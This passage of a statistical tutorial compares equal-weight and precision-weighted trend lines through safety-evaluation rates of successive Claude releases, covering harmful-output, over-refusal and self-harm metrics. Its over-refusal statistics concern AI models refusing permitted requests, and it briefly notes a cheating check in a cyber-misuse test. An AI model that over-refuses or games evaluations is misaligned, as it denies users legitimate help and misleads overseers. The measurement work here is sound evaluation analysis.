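weighted slope = equal-weight slope + weighted slope of the equal-weight residuals

The second term is zero if all the weights are equal, because ordinary least squares leaves residuals with no trend. It is also zero if every point lies on the line. A heavily weighted release can lie far below the line without tilting it if it sits at the weighted centre of the series. Weighting changes the slope only when the residuals of the heavily weighted releases have a trend, such as when those releases lie above the line early in the series and below it later.

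The running data fit this description.

| Release | Residual from equal-weight line, points | Coefficient, precision weights | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.021 | −0.388 | +0.008 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.253 | −0.048 | −0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.443 | +0.258 | −0.114 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.211 | +0.177 | +0.037 |

The products add up to −0.081. Adding this to the equal-weight slope of +0.006 gives the precision-weighted slope of −0.075. Sonnet 5 alone contributes more than the whole difference between the two slopes.

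### Three series in which the fits agree

The next table applies the identity to the running example and the three other series. All slopes are in percentage points per release, and the half-widths account only for sampling error.

| Series | Equal-weight slope | Weighted slope of residuals | Precision-weighted slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful-output rate, claude.ai | +0.006 ± 0.052 | −0.081 | −0.075 ± 0.047 |
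| Harmful-output rate, API | +0.365 ± 0.067 | +0.010 | +0.375 ± 0.065 |
| Over-refusal rate, claude.ai | +0.081 ± 0.032 | −0.019 | +0.062 ± 0.032 |
| Appropriate responses on self-harm, API | +2.9 ± 4.4 | −0.1 | +2.8 ± 4.3 |

The four harmful-output rates on the API lie almost on a line. The heaviest release has 2.6 times the weight of the lightest, but no rate is more than 0.09 points from the equal-weight line, so weighting barely changes the fit. The weighted and equal-weight fits both show the models getting worse.

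The self-harm series comes from multi-turn tests in which a simulated user discusses suicide or self-harm. The rate is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a positive slope means improvement. The four rates are 61%, 58%, 63% and 69%, with half-widths of 10, 14, 10 and 9 points. If those are 95% half-widths, Fable 5 had about 50 conversations and the others 90 to 100 each. In both fits, the rise could be due to chance. Testers would need 2.3 times as many conversations to shrink the slope's half-width to the size of the slope, and no choice of weights can make up for that shortage. Anthropic calls Opus 5's performance on the topic comparable to that of Opus 4.8, and its reviewers found improvements in some respects and regressions in others.

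The over-refusal rates on claude.ai are 0.55%, 0.49%, 1.54% and 0.47%. Sonnet 5's rate of 1.54% is 0.74 points above the equal-weight line, a larger residual than any in the running data. Sonnet 5 has the widest interval in this series, so precision weighting reduces its influence slightly and the slope changes little. Both fits show a significant deterioration, although the newest release has the lowest rate of the four. Cochran's Q, which would average 2 if the true rates lay on a line, is about 340, so a line describes these data badly even though the two fits agree closely.

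### Disagreement as a warning

If the true rates lie on a straight line, both fits estimate the same slope, and their estimates differ only because of noise. A large gap is therefore evidence against some part of the model. In the running data, sampling error alone can't explain the gap of 0.081.

The gap is much less surprising if releases also deviate from the line at random. If the between-release standard deviation is 0.39 points, as estimated from the running data, the gap would have a standard error of 0.088. A line with random deviations can therefore explain the disagreement, in which case the precision weights are wrong.

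Survey researchers have a formal test for differences between weighted and unweighted estimates. DuMouchel and Duncan (1981), in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*, studied weights that compensate for over- and under-sampling of particular groups. They assumed that all observations were equally noisy and did not consider weighting to account for unequal noise. That assumption is suitable when the real differences between releases are much larger than their sampling error.

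An analyst can run the test with ordinary least squares. It adds two predictors to the line, the weight w and the weight times the release number:

rate = a + bx + gw + kwx

If g and k are both zero, the weights provide no information about the rates beyond the line itself. DuMouchel and Duncan proved that testing for this is equivalent to testing whether the weighted and unweighted fits differ. The F statistic compares the reduction in squared residuals from the two extra terms with the squared residuals that remain. Each is divided by its degrees of freedom, which are p and n − 2p if the original model has p coefficients and there are n observations.

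A straight line has two coefficients and the extended model has four, so four releases leave 4 − 4 = 0 degrees of freedom. The extended model then passes through every point, leaving no scatter for comparison. The test can be run on slightly longer series but has little power, as this calculation shows. The calculation assumes normal noise and weight-linked departures that are, on average, as large as the rest of the scatter.

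| Releases | Degrees of freedom left | F needed for significance at 5% | Chance of detecting the departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | none exists | none |
| 5 | 1 | 199.5 | 10% |
| 6 | 2 | 19.0 | 18% |
| 8 | 4 | 6.9 | 39% |
| 20 | 16 | 3.6 | about 95% |

A non-significant result from six or eight releases is therefore very weak evidence that the weights are harmless. Even with a long series, a bad model can pass the test because, as DuMouchel and Duncan point out, an omitted predictor doesn't always make the weighted and unweighted fits differ.

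DuMouchel and Duncan recommend treating a significant difference between the weighted and unweighted fits as a reason to look for what the model lacks. In their example, they predicted the years of schooling of 658 young Americans. Their first model gave an F of 1.7 (p = 0.056), and the two fits differed most on mother's education, local unemployment, and two of the race and sex groups. Adding interactions between these variables reduced F to 0.97, and they then preferred the unweighted estimates.

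In the running data, the obvious explanation is the thinking setting, since Anthropic tested only the two heavily weighted releases with thinking both on and off. Giving the thinking-only releases their own level removes 88% of the squared residuals. Both slopes are then negative, at −0.11 with equal weights and −0.16 with precision weights. But the explanation looks poor in light of Anthropic's September table, which puts Fable 5 at 0.46% instead of 1.49%, because the two thinking-only releases then differ by a full percentage point.

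In *Are Survey Weights Needed?*, Bollen, Biemer and colleagues (2016) review diagnostic tests of this kind. They observe that researchers rarely test whether weighting is necessary and sometimes follow their field's custom instead of the evidence.

### Leaving out one release at a time

With four releases, refitting the line without each one in turn is more informative than a formal test. These are the slopes for the running data.

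| Release left out | Equal-weight slope | Precision-weighted slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.006 ± 0.052 | −0.075 ± 0.047 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.015 ± 0.099 | −0.015 ± 0.099 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.042 ± 0.052 | −0.054 ± 0.047 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.069 ± 0.057 | +0.086 ± 0.055 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.205 ± 0.057 | −0.222 ± 0.057 |

Adding or removing a single model affects the slope more than the choice of weights does. In any one row, the two slopes differ by at most 0.10, while within each column they span about 0.3. Arguing about the right weights for these four rates is therefore partly misplaced.

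On the API, the harmful-output slope stays between +0.30 and +0.41 under both fits whichever release is left out, so the upward trend doesn't depend on any one model. The deterioration in over-refusals disappears without Sonnet 5. The slopes are then −0.024 and −0.026, each with a half-width of about 0.03.

A stable result doesn't prove that the trend will continue. Leaving out one release also doesn't reveal an error that several releases share, such as a change of grader halfway through the series.

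### Three meanings of "improvement"

People disagree over trends partly because "improvement" can refer to three different claims. The same data can support one claim and contradict another, and each needs its own interval.

The claim that the latest release is better than the previous one compares two rates, so testing it requires an interval for their difference but no trend line. Opus 5's natural predecessor is Opus 4.8. The harmful-output rate on claude.ai rose from 1.21% for Opus 4.8 to 1.46% for Opus 5, a change of +0.25 ± 0.17 points. This comparison suggests worsening, although the precision-weighted trend line through all four releases slopes downward.

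The interval assumes independent responses. If responses to the same prompt were as strongly correlated as in Miller's translated mathematics problems, the interval's half-width would grow to 0.30 and the change would no longer be significant. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could recover some of the lost precision. The comparison also mixes conditions, because the Opus 5 rate covers thinking only. In September, Anthropic wrote that the next model in the class, Opus 5.5, had a slightly lower single-turn harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

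Some differences are large enough that the exact interval hardly matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives an over-refusal rate of 0.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. The article doesn't report half-widths, but a drop of that size would be significant with about 300 independent responses from each model.

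**The average slope is downward.** With equal weights, the half-width is 0.05 for a claim about these four releases, where only sampling error matters, and about 0.75 for a claim about the developer's general tendency.

**The next release will be better.** A forecast needs a prediction interval, which allows for the next release's own distance from the line. With k releases and equal weights, its half-width is

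t × s × √(1 + 1/k + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

where t and s are the multiplier and the noise standard deviation behind the slope's ±0.75 interval, and x₀ is the number of the next release. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new release's own deviation, 1/k for the uncertain height of the line, and the last term for its uncertain slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For release 4 in the running data the three terms are 1, 0.25 and 1.25, so the half-width is

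4.30 × 0.39 × √2.5 = 2.66 points

The predicted rate is 1.26%, and the interval runs from below zero to 3.9%. A longer series would narrow the interval, but even if the analyst knew the trend line exactly, a between-release standard deviation of 0.39 would leave a half-width of 0.77.

The next release can also be likely to improve without a downward trend. Opus 5's rate is 0.21 points above the equal-weight line, and the model predicts that the next release will be closer to that line. Under the same assumptions, release 4 had about a 61% chance of a lower rate than Opus 5, although the fitted slope was slightly above zero.

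Anthropic reported a claude.ai rate of 0.47% ± 0.08 for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1. That is lower than Opus 5's rate and inside the prediction interval, but the interval was so wide that a rate outside it would have been unlikely.

The forecast from the API series was easier to prove wrong, because the four points lie so close to a line that the prediction interval for the next release was 4.07% ± 0.57. Fable 5.1's rate was 5.33% ± 0.73. Allowing for its unusually large sampling error raises the upper limit of the prediction only to about 5.0%, so the deterioration was steeper than the line implied. The test itself seems to have changed little, since the September table gives the same API rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 as the July one.

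Fable 5.1 most likely fell outside the prediction interval because the first four points were close to a line partly by luck. The 95% interval for the between-release standard deviation on the API extends up to about 0.5 points. At that value, the prediction interval would have reached 5.6% and included Fable 5.1.

### Choosing the weights after seeing the results

If the true trend is flat, a 95% interval will exclude zero 5% of the time, provided that the analyst chose the method in advance. An analyst who tries both fits and reports whichever is significant has two chances of a false alarm. For the sample sizes in the running data, the two slopes have a correlation of 0.90 if sampling error is the only noise, so the false alarm rate rises only from 5% to about 7%.

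The chance of a false alarm rises further if the analyst can also choose the API or claude.ai, the July or the September table, and which product classes to include. Five independent choices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 23% of the time. The ten slopes in the leave-one-out table include four significant improvements, two significant deteriorations and four non-significant results, so an analyst with a conclusion in mind could find support for it.

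Ignoring between-release variance produces far more false trends than switching weights does. Suppose the true slope is zero and the releases scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The precision-weighted fit, with an interval that reflects only sampling error, would then show a significant trend in about 81% of series, half of them improvements. The equal-weight fit with the same kind of interval would show one in 77%. Choosing the method in advance does not prevent these false trends if the interval omits between-release variance, the main source of noise.

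Revising a model after a failed test has a similar drawback. DuMouchel and Duncan advise caution about their final estimates because the data had suggested the form of the model. They refitted it to 209 siblings left out of the original analysis. Most results were similar, but the interaction between a child's sex and the mother's education changed sign. Safety analysts rarely have a spare set of releases, so the equivalent check is to write down the model and test it on the next release.

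### What to publish with a trend

Most of the uncertainty about the running data comes from information that Anthropic has and its readers don't. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check a trend should publish five things for each release:

- **Counts.** The number of events and the number of responses, separately for each thinking setting and language. Readers then don't have to work backwards from a rounded half-width, and a rate of 0% or 100% keeps its sample size.
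- **Prompts.** The number of distinct prompts in each category, which of them changed since the last release, and which earlier models answered the new set.
- **Clusters.** The number of responses per prompt and an interval that allows for the grouping. Anthropic does give the structure of its new influence-operations test, which has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. At a rate of 50%, 160 independent conversations would have a half-width of 8 points. If conversations from one scenario had a correlation of 0.3, it would be 15.
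- **The grader.** Its version, its instructions and its error rates against human labels. Anthropic describes the grading of its single-turn test as deliberately conservative, and says that many of the responses flagged for Fable 5.1 actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A reader who knows this can interpret the level of the rate better, but needs the error rates to judge the trend.
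- **Both fits.** The equal-weight and precision-weighted slopes, with intervals that include between-release variance, and a note of which fit the developer chose beforehand as the main one.

For the running data, the last item would read "+0.006 ± 0.75 points per release with equal weights and −0.075 ± 0.80 with rescaled precision weights, from four releases." Readers can see from this that the direction of the trend is unresolved with either set of weights.

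Developers can also make weighting less important before testing starts. When Anthropic revised an automated test of resistance to cyber misuse for the Fable 5.1 card, it removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with eight runs for each. Because the models had equal numbers of runs on the same tasks, any remaining differences in their weights come from their results, not from sample size.
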